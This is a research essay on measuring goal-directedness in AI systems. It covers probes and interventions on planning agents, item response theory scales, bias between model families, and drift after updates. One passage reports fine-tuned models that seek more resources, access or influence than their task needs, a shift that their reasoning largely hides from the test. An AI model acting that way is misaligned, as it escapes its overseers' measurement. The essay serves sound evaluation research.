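Larger environments have too many reward functions to enumerate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed source, the ratio is p / (1 − p). High scores are therefore sensitive to small errors in p, since the ratio rises from 9 to 19 as p goes from 0.90 to 0.95.

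They first tried this on 10,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in one state forever, followed by how many other states it could reach from those it visited. Policies rated as more goal-directed were less likely to stay in one state and could reach more others, which fits earlier theoretical work on power-seeking.

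A second version of the measure compares sparse rewards, which only a few states or transitions provide, with dense ones, on the idea that an agent has to look further ahead when rewards are rare. The classifiers for the small problems weren't good enough to make this distinction. In a larger simulation, where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, a classifier learned to distinguish the two training methods but failed an important check. When the researchers altered 70 to 80 actions in each working policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings hardly changed. They suspect that the classifier was measuring something else, such as how often a policy stays in the same state.

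For language models, they proposed an analogy with sparse and dense training signals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths problems, using either every token or only one or ten random tokens as the training signal. They then trained a classifier on the activations of models tuned on one dataset and used it to rank models tuned on another. The classifier ranked them in the expected order, with the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then the densely trained ones.

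This is decent evidence that the training signal leaves a detectable trace in the activations, but much weaker evidence about goal-directedness, because learning from one random token is very different from learning to pursue a distant reward. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth for goal-directedness outside toy examples. They also haven't shown that the classifier works on other types of model, and one that reads Llama's activations can't be used directly on a network with a different number of activations.

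### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Interventions provide stronger evidence than classification alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent network without a built-in planner or model of the game. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times per move.

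For each square, the researchers probed whether and in which direction the agent would later push a box off it, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Linear probes given only the 32 numbers for a square did far better than probes given the board directly. The decoded directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting.

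To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these vectors with random ones of similar length:

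| Layer | Agent's route: probe / random | Box's route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

These results are hard to explain unless the agent acts on an internal plan. The random vectors' effects varied a lot, but the probe's vectors did much better on average at every layer.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) could read the plan in a network of the same design without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high value typically means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing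 the same to 37 random path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

They also found that some of the network's weights build plans by extending a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

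Reading the channels directly gave better control than probes. When the researchers tried to change single moves, they succeeded 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 82.5% with a box probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, so a probe can predict well and still poorly reflect what the network uses.

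But even a strong causal effect doesn't measure goal-directedness. The most successful interventions, with a 99.7% success rate, were on channels that hold only the next move. A system that reacts by reflex must also have some internal signal for its next move, and changing that signal would control it equally well.

The two studies' success rates can't be compared either, because Bush and colleagues required the agent to solve a whole level by a different route, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues counted a single changed move as a success.

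### From one architecture to another

Bush and colleagues repeated their method on other networks and found that the layer where probes were most accurate was often not the layer where interventions worked best. In a recurrent network with nine layers, probes for box movements were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but interventions worked much better at layer 6. In a ResNet, an image-processing network without recurrent connections, box probes improved until about the tenth layer, but interventions were already very successful at the first.

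In both networks, the researchers had to multiply the probe's vectors by four to steer the agent. A comparison at one fixed strength could therefore make a network appear to have no plan. A fairer test would try every layer and a range of strengths, and compare each result with the effect of random vectors of the same length.

The same question applies to a transformer: if we change its internal representation of its route, does it take the new route and still reach the goal? A tester could give GPT-OSS-20B a grid with a short and a long route, like the Sokoban agent's. Arghal and colleagues had already written each cell as one token, so the tester has an obvious place to look for information about that cell.

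However, a token in this kind of transformer can draw only on the tokens before it. If the goal is in the bottom row, the activations for the top row can't contain the route to it, because the model hasn't reached the goal's token yet. The route would have to be in activations after the grid, perhaps all in one place. Bush and colleagues say that probably not every agent stores its plan with a separate location for each square, and that when an agent doesn't, a researcher may have to probe all of a layer's activations together.

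Written reasoning further complicates these tests, because a model that has already written "down twice, then right" can reread that plan after the tester changes its activations. The coding model studied by Sen Sharma and colleagues similarly seemed to recover its goal from the task description. A failed intervention would therefore be weak evidence that the model has no plan, unless the tester maintained the change throughout the reasoning or also edited the text.

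Earlier work cited by Arghal and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. A GPT model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board that influenced its predictions. The model represented the current position, not a plan, but the result shows that this kind of intervention can work on a transformer.

If the test succeeded on both kinds of system, we could say that both act on an internal route. We still couldn't rank them by how easily a tester can steer them, because an agent that switches routes after a small nudge might have a clear plan or might be only weakly committed to its plan.

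### Translating between networks

Probes don't normally transfer from one network to another because the coordinates of activations are arbitrary. Suppose a layer produces activations h and the next layer multiplies them by weights W. Now replace h with Mh, where M is any invertible matrix, and W with WM⁻¹. The result is the same:

(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

The two networks behave identically, but a probe trained on the first may fail completely on the second. In the simplest case, M swaps two activations, so the probe reads the wrong one.

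This may help to explain an experiment that *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* presents as evidence against probing for goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. But if the networks had hidden layers, networks that behaved identically could have had very different weights. Comparing the networks' outputs on the same inputs would avoid this problem.

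Several methods try to remove arbitrary coordinates by giving two networks the same inputs. Representation similarity measures whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. This works for networks of different widths, and rotating the activations doesn't affect it. But it compares whole representations, so if 98% of the variation in activations concerns the walls and 2% the goal, two networks can look almost identical even if only one represents the goal.

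A shared sparse dictionary breaks the activations of both networks into a common set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and gives each feature a separate vector in each network. A tester could then look for a goal feature that both networks have. The lengths of its two vectors wouldn't show which network represents the goal more strongly, because each network has its own scale. The tester can also transfer a probe by learning a map from one network's activations to the other's. If the map is too flexible, it may calculate the answer itself, so it needs the same control tasks as a probe.

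All three methods can match representations that track different things. Suppose one CoinRun agent tracks the coin and another tracks the end of the level. Unless some of the shared levels place the coin away from the end, the two representations will be correlated, and a dictionary could easily merge them into one feature. To compare a language model with a game-playing agent, the tester must also first decide which text corresponds to which picture.

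The Sokoban studies instead suggest matching representations by what they do. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled channels automatically by how well they predicted later movements, and found similar path channels in four other networks trained from different random starting points. The channel for "right" did not need to have the same number in each network. Bush and colleagues used a similar approach across architectures, training new probes for the same concept in every network and then intervening.

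Two representations have the same causal role if the same changes in the situation affect them and changing them affects behaviour in the same way. A recurrent network and a ResNet can meet this condition without sharing any coordinates. In measurement invariance terms, meeting it is evidence for something like the configural level, because both networks have the same kind of structure. It doesn't establish equal loadings or intercepts, so a value twice as high in one network needn't mean a stronger goal than in the other.

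### Whose categories are these?

Researchers choose the concepts they probe for, so they may find their own categories in the network. Rajcic and Søgaard object that a system can pursue a goal without representing it in the observer's terms. A mouse may search for something yellow and reliably find cheese, although nothing in its head stands for cheese. They also cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in mouse brains that tracked progress through a task instead of representing the goal itself. A probe for the goal could miss it in both cases.

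The Sokoban work has examples of this problem. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path channels as a plan, but also say that they resemble a value function, an estimate of how good each action is. The agent's training penalised every step, yet the channels don't encode route length. The agent prefers short routes because they usually connect a box to its target first. A researcher who probed for route length might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the agent had no preference for short routes.

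The best reply is that researchers can use a label to make predictions that may turn out to be false. Bush and colleagues looked for the same movement concept in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man and found little sign of it, though they had more success with a version of the concept limited to the next 16 steps. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of their agent's 96 channels and left them unlabelled. Their account of the others led them to predict that strengthening the weights that extend routes would help the agent plan over longer distances. After they multiplied those weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

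I find this reply a convincing defence of the claim that the network has a plan-like state, because an arbitrary label would be unlikely to predict the effect of such a change. It is a less convincing defence of a goal-directedness score. The labels "plan" and "value function" could both correctly predict the effect of the same intervention, yet a tester who scored planning might rank two networks differently from one who scored the strength of values.

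## How could a common scale be built from a few dozen related models?

Interventions can show that two networks both act on an internal plan, but they don't put the networks on one scale. For that, test developers usually go back to scores on tasks and apply item response theory (IRT), which separates how hard an item is from how much of the trait a system has. A common version gives the probability P that a system passes an item:

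P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the system's trait level, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination. A system whose trait level equals the difficulty passes half the time. With a discrimination of 1, a system passes 73% of the time if it is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. With a discrimination of 2, a system one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so it fits floors and ceilings better than a linear model.

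Only the differences between trait levels and difficulties affect the predictions. Adding 5 to every trait level and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every trait level and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Two laboratories that fit the model separately can therefore get different numbers for the same system. Linking converts one laboratory's numbers to the other's scale.

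Suppose two systems took both laboratories' tests. The first laboratory puts them at 0 and 1, and the second puts them at 0.5 and 2.5. The conversion is then

second scale = 2 × first scale + 0.5

and a system at 1.5 on the first scale belongs at 3.5 on the second. Shared items work the same way, because difficulties and trait levels are on the same scale. Linking through systems assumes that both tests measure the same trait. Linking through items assumes that the shared items are equally hard for both groups of systems.

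Two shared systems are enough to calculate a conversion between scales, but not a reliable one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the results of seven models on two versions of METR's time-horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor. With six or seven shared systems, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 1 only if that difference was at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 systems, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

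### Epoch's capability index

Capability researchers have already built a common scale from incomplete data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as if it were one large item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The research institute Epoch AI uses this method, with different units, for its continuously updated Capabilities Index.

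The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Chains of shared models and benchmarks make up for the missing scores. A very weak and a very strong model may have no informative benchmark in common, because the weak one fails everything hard and the strong one passes everything easy, but they can be linked through models in between that have scores on both easy and hard benchmarks. To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

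The index also predicts an outside measure, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, better than most single benchmarks do. A scale of goal-directedness would need a similar check, but there is no agreed outside measure for it.

Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, and acknowledge that it can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Their prediction errors vary partly by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the developers optimise for different things. In a test of a single trait, the same pattern would suggest differential item functioning (DIF), and the ranking would depend on the mix of benchmarks. Adding more coding benchmarks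 would probably raise the Claude models' estimates.

If one developer's models had the same advantage on every benchmark, the formula would assign them a higher capability. That is mostly appropriate for a capability index, but it is a serious problem for measuring goal-directedness, because the advantage might come from better map reading or a familiar harness.

The distances between models are less certain than their order, because they depend on the shape of the curve. Costa linked the scores of six models on the benchmark MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With the S-shaped curve undone, the slope was 0.98, which suggests a simple shift in difficulty. With raw percentages it was 1.31, as if MMLU-Pro had also widened the gaps between models.

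### Why a tendency is harder to scale than an ability

A capability benchmark has an answer key, and more ability shouldn't lower the score on any item. Tests of tendencies often lack both properties. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A stricter model therefore tends to score higher on some safety items and lower on others. One factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, whereas three explained 77%.

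Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a different curve for tendencies that can be too weak or too strong:

P = A × σ(a(θ − lower limit)) × σ(a(upper limit − θ))

The factor A makes the curve peak at 1 halfway between the limits. One of the paper's examples offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. On the paper's scale of risk aversion, the limits of this item are −3 and 1, and a model at either limit succeeds about half of the time. This item alone can't distinguish a model at −3 from one at 1, but a second item with limits of, say, 0 and 4 could.

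Goal pursuit follows the same pattern whenever effort uses up a limited resource. Suppose two agents each have 20 steps to measure four blocks and build the tallest tower. An agent that measures each block once will often choose the wrong blocks, and one that measures each block ten times will run out of steps. The standard curve would give both agents a low trait level.

This method is also useful when there are few models, because GPT-4.1 read each item and set its limits according to a written rubric, so the scale didn't depend on which other models took the test. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides rubrics and items for more tendencies. The drawback is that the scale depends on the annotator's judgement, and you can't tell from the rubric whether a limit is right for one model family but wrong for another.

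### When every item favours one family

Item response models, like factor analysis, can't tell a bias that all items share from a real difference in the trait. Suppose that three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for family A, that every discrimination is 1, and that A's models have a trait level of 0. Two explanations fit family B's results equally well:

| | Easy item | Medium item | Hard item |
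|---|---|---|---|
| Family A passes | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Family B passes | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Difficulty for B if its trait level is 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty for B if its trait level is 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

On the first explanation, B is more goal-directed. On the second, the families are equally goal-directed and every item is one unit easier for B. A mixture also fits, such as a trait level of 0.4 and items that are 0.6 units easier. More data of the same kind couldn't distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same percentages.

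An anchor item can settle the matter. Suppose a fourth item has a difficulty of 0, and there are good reasons to think it is equally hard for both families. If B's models pass it 73% of the time, their trait level really is higher, but if they pass it 50% of the time, the other three items favoured them. The reasons for thinking the item is equally hard have to come from outside the scores, because the scores can't reveal a bias that the items share.

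### Two possible anchors

One candidate is a pair of tasks in which the goal and a decoy swap roles. For example, a grid could contain a key and a coin, and the prompt would name the key as the goal in half of the runs and the coin in the other half. Arghal and colleagues' grids with useless keys show how to build such tasks, but this proposal would need its own validation.

Suppose model A reaches the goal 88% of the time when the goal is the key and 50% of the time when it is the coin, while model B reaches either goal 73% of the time. Averaging the percentages gives B the higher score, 73% to 69%. But the item response model uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are about 2 and 0 for A and 1 and 1 for B. Both average 1, so the two models pursue the assigned goal equally strongly on this scale. A's preference for keys, measured as half the difference between its two log-odds, is also 1.

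The swap cancels a preference only if the preference raises the score in one version as much as it lowers it in the other. It doesn't cancel anything that helps in both versions, such as skill at reading the map, so the pair could serve as an anchor only for models that a tester has already matched on that skill.

The other candidate is a set of reference agents with a known degree of randomness, like the policies on which MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG. Making them the fixed points of a scale for language models is again a proposal. If an agent moves at random with probability ε (epsilon) and exactly one of four moves is best, then

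share of optimal moves = 1 − ε + ε/4

An agent with ε = 0.2 makes 85% optimal moves. Running it through two harnesses would show whether their step limits and scoring rules give the same behaviour the same score.

Comparing a score with those of such agents gives it a concrete meaning but doesn't explain it. GPT-OSS-20B's share of optimal moves was 97.3% on the smallest grid and 78.7% on the largest, which by the formula correspond to an ε of about 0.04 and 0.28. The model errs more on the larger grid, whereas a reference agent's randomness is the same at every grid size. These agents also don't read the prompt, so comparing models with them can't reveal whether its wording favours one family.

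Reference agents made from language models would read the prompt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models system prompts for seven levels of each tendency, from −3 to +3. The correlation between the prompted level and the measured level was at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and tendency, but for one Qwen 3 model it was 0.30 for introversion and 0.41 for risk aversion. Two models given the same prompt may therefore have different levels of the trait.

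### How many respondents is a model?

Running one model a thousand times doesn't provide a thousand respondents. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared 175 people with 50 runs each of five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In every round, the player chose one of six potions as a goal and tried to find its recipe. People explored in different ways, while most models exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly. Runs of the same model varied little.

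This happened even though the temperature was 1 and the runs used ten versions of the task. The study measured which goals a model chooses, not how strongly it pursues them, so goal-directedness might vary more. But the result is still a good reason not to treat 50 runs as if they were 50 people.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much such similarity matters:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

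Here n is the total number of observations, m is the number in each group, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variance that lies between groups. If 90% of the variance in a test lies between models, fifty runs of each of five models count as 250 / (1 + 49 × 0.9), or about 5.5 independent observations. If only half of the variance lies between models, they count as about 10.

The same applies to models with shared ancestry, such as those fine-tuned from the same base model, because a quirk in one is likely to appear in the others. If 40 models come from five families of eight, and half of the variance lies between families, they count as 40 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 9 independent models. A tester would have to estimate the actual between-family share for each test, which is difficult with only five families.

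Whether it matters that the models are related depends on the question. If the question is which of two models scores higher on a fixed test, each model is one respondent, and more runs make its score more precise. If the question is how one model's behaviour varies with the prompt, its runs are the population. But to estimate how hard an item is for language models in general, including future ones, only additional families provide much new information.

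### Item response studies of model families

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) described the use of IRT to detect DIF across model families as "still nascent". Larger studies have since appeared, but they cover safety and capability benchmarks, not goal-directedness.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models on 398 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models at similar levels of overall refusal, and 13 items showed differential item functioning (DIF). When they instead matched the models separately on direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, only one item still showed DIF.

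A total score can create DIF when it combines different traits. Suppose two models have the same total, but one refuses dangerous requests and recites copyrighted lyrics, while the other does the reverse. They will differ on individual items even if none of the items is biased. A goal-directedness score that combined persistence with resistance to distraction could cause the same problem. However, Stewart and colleagues warn that matching within item types may also hide real differences between developers, and that the similarity of models from one developer may have inflated the original count.

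They also found no DIF between closed and open models, although closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507. This doesn't prove that the whole gap is real, because a bias shared by all items would also affect the estimate of refusal used for matching.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) used far more models, between 1,823 and 5,000 for each of five capability benchmarks, but from only five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. To limit the influence of near-copies, Zheng and Yang ranked only one model per owner and family. They then rescored the models on the half of the items with the smallest differences between families, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty.

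The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 30.9–47.1% of pairs from different families that were originally within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with a median of 11.4–25.2% for random halves of the items. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the rate was no higher than for random halves. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and the pattern on the other four held when the researchers excluded models whose names suggested that they were merged, distilled or otherwise derived.

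Testers can't yet assume that a neutral-looking item will make a good anchor. Zheng and Yang had two language models compare 250 items that had large differences between families with 250 similar items that didn't, and no broad type of content reliably distinguished the two sets. More specific features might distinguish them.

Small samples also make the item parameters unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept on average only 28% of that discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions that pulled extreme values towards typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the methods fast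 enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings when the set of models is small or its abilities don't follow a normal distribution.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) reports useful item parameters from as few as five models. It gets more information from each answer by analysing which wrong option the model chose. However, predicting answers well doesn't show that an item is equally hard for every model family.

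### A minimal procedure

With a few dozen models, a defensible attempt at a common scale would look roughly like this:

1. Fix the definition of goal-directedness, the model versions, the harness, the prompts and the budgets for moves and reasoning. Decide in advance how to score refusals, cheating and unfinished runs.
2. Write items that cover a wide range of difficulty and try them on a small panel of models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an item if at least one panel member passes it 20–80% of the time. Treat a whole run as one item, because each move in a grid depends on the moves before it.
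3. Choose the anchors and publish the reasons for them before looking at scores by family.
4. Include as many families as possible, with only a few models from each, and record what is known about their ancestry. Add reference agents to check the scoring.
5. Run every item several times on every system, and treat the runs as repeated measurements of that system.
6. Test whether one dimension is enough. Then fit the simplest adequate model, with prior assumptions to stabilise it, and refit it with each family left out in turn.
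7. Test the other items for DIF against the anchors. Repeat the analysis with every other defensible set of anchors.
8. Publish uncertainty intervals that reflect the choice of families, models, items and anchors as well as the variation between runs. Release the results for each item, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends, so that others can try different anchors.

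Even a careful study may not justify a single number. If it takes several dimensions to explain the results on the test items, the tester should publish a profile, for example with separate scores for persistence and resistance to distraction. Averaging these scores would require the tester to decide how much each one matters, which can't be determined from the data.

If one dimension is enough but the distances depend on the anchors, a ranking is still possible. Suppose family B leads family A by 1.0 units with one set of anchors and by 0.3 with another, and both intervals exclude zero. The tester can then rank B above A but shouldn't say by how much. If a third, equally defensible set puts A ahead by 0.2, the tester shouldn't rank them. If no anchor can be justified independently of the scores, the tester can still publish the success rates on each task but shouldn't present the gap between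 families as a difference in goal-directedness.

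## What has to be checked again when a model is updated or distilled?

A common scale holds for the model versions that a tester used to build it. After an update, a score can change even if the model is as goal-directed as before. Suppose a model reached the goal square in 80% of grids before the update and 70% afterwards. It may now pursue the goal less strongly, or it may pursue the goal as strongly as before but write "go right" where the harness accepts only "right". In the second case, the harness discards some of the model's moves, which makes the test harder for it. An unchanged score can also mislead, because a loss of effort and a gain in skill may cancel out.

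The tester may not know that an update has happened. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, distinguishes version drift, where a provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name.

### What each kind of change can break

The table lists common changes, roughly from the smallest to the largest. A new release often combines several of them.

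| Change | What may break | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or harness | Item difficulty; loadings, if a memory tool helps mainly on long tasks; scoring, if the output format changes | Run the same weights under the old and the new settings |
| Quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) | Capability estimates; long tasks more than short ones; probes, because activations shift | Repeat the subtasks, compare results by task length, and test the probes on new activations |
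| Further post-training | Difficulty of items that resemble the training data; capability estimates; probes; secrecy of items; rates of refusal and unfinished runs | Test items for DIF against the anchors, add fresh items, retrain the probes, and count refusals and unfinished runs |
| New base model | All of the above, and loadings if strong models reach the ceiling | Run a full bridge study with harder items, and build new probes |
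| Distillation | The student's capability estimates; the link between copied actions and the goal; probes | Repeat the subtasks on the student, and change the situation to see whether it adapts |

Small changes can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose quantisation lowers a model's chance of a correct move from 99.5% to 99%. Someone who looks at single moves will hardly notice, but if a task takes 50 moves and one mistake ruins it, the success rate falls from 78% to 61%. GD can account for this loss of ability only if the tester repeats the subtasks on the quantised model.

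Old capability estimates also distort GD when a model improves. In the earlier tower example, random choices gave 15.0 cm, the predicted height was 18.0 cm and GD was 0.67. After an update that makes its height estimates more accurate, the model builds a 17.4 cm tower, and new subtask tests would predict 18.6 cm. Its GD is still 2.4 / 3.6 = 0.67, but a tester who keeps the old prediction will calculate 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80 and wrongly report a rise in goal-directedness. MEG doesn't use a capability estimate, but nearly identical policies can have very different MEG scores, so even a small update can change the score a lot.

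A developer may also train the new version on the test items, deliberately or not. A tester can detect this by keeping an unpublished set of equally hard items. Suppose the old version scores 60% on both sets, while the new one scores 80% on the published items and 65% on the unpublished ones. Of the 20-point gain on the published items, about 5 points probably come from real improvement and the other 15 from familiarity with those items. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, similarly recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh one.

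### A fine-tuned model that passed its test

Even a careful test may miss a large change if it uses only one setting. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful, and then asked them questions unrelated to medicine. One set tested self-interest, meaning whether a model seeks more resources, access or influence than its task needs. Self-interest differs from goal-directedness, but a test of goal pursuit would face the same problems.

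One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. The table shows how many percentage points less often it gave the unselfish answer than a copy that Kaplan had fine-tuned only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning off, the model's behaviour changed steadily as the share of harmful answers in its training data rose, but with reasoning on, the same weights looked unchanged until harmful answers made up most of the data. When they made up 75%, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four fifths of the change. A developer who shortened a model's reasoning to save money could therefore shift its behaviour considerably without any new training. Testers comparing two versions should run each with reasoning on and off, where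 the provider allows it.

Comparing the fine-tuned models with a copy trained on correct advice was important, because even that harmless training changed the model. With reasoning off, the copy's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the original's. With reasoning on, the copy ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the questions, which the original almost never did. Unfinished runs alone could change a goal-directedness score, depending on whether the tester drops them or counts them as failures.

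Kaplan also measured how far the models' activations had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking. In Qwen, training on correct advice produced about twice the shift that harmful content then added, although the copy trained on correct advice did not give more selfish answers. On some traits, two training runs on the same data with different random starting points could differ by up to about 20% of the full shift. A shift therefore shows that training changed the network, but testers need a harmless comparison run to tell whether it changed the trait.

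Kaplan induced these changes deliberately in two small models, so the results don't show how often a developer's own updates have such effects.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

An early study of real updates led to a dispute over what had changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

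GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June version no longer reasoned step by step when the prompt asked it to. Without that request, its accuracy fell by only 8.6 points, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, so most of the 33-point drop came from the lost reasoning.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, objected that this version had tested the models only on prime numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and so scored well, while the June version nearly always answered "composite" and scored terribly. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, all four models did about equally badly. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items has the same weakness.

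The later version of the paper has 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still dropped sharply. The choice of composites may explain why the critics got a different result. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. The critics excluded composites with factors that small. A model that checks only a few small factors before labeling a number prime would do well on the paper's composites and badly on the critics'. The same update can therefore look like a large loss or no loss, depending on the test items.

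The critics argued more generally that capability is different from behaviour, and that fine-tuning can suppress an ability without removing it. This is a strong objection to calling the June version less capable, but a much weaker one to a test of goal-directedness. If a model can still reason step by step but no longer does so when the task requires it, its GD should fall.

Another of the reported changes came from the scoring rule. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add text around its code, and the researchers counted a program as successful only if it ran exactly as written. The critics pointed out that this rule penalised the model for trying to be helpful and didn't check whether the code itself was correct. A goal-directedness test with a strict output format could also lower a model's score because of formatting alone.

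### Changes behind an unchanged name

Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. More recent studies report changes in a model whose name stayed the same, though the quality of their evidence varies.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an extreme change in a score. The researchers used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o to evaluate an agent that adapts to feedback, and calculated a "coupling" score for the evaluator's influence. The score averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. After checking that the protocol and the model identifier were the same, the researchers concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but a fault in the software that processes the answers could also produce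 eight exact zeros.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in infrastructure was the cause, but a single failure in a small manual study could just as easily be random variation.

To tell drift from randomness, a tester needs to know how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent three models the same set of thousands of prompts about moral dilemmas twice, days to weeks apart. The two answers matched 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Yet Luna's average position on the dilemmas moved by less than 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1.

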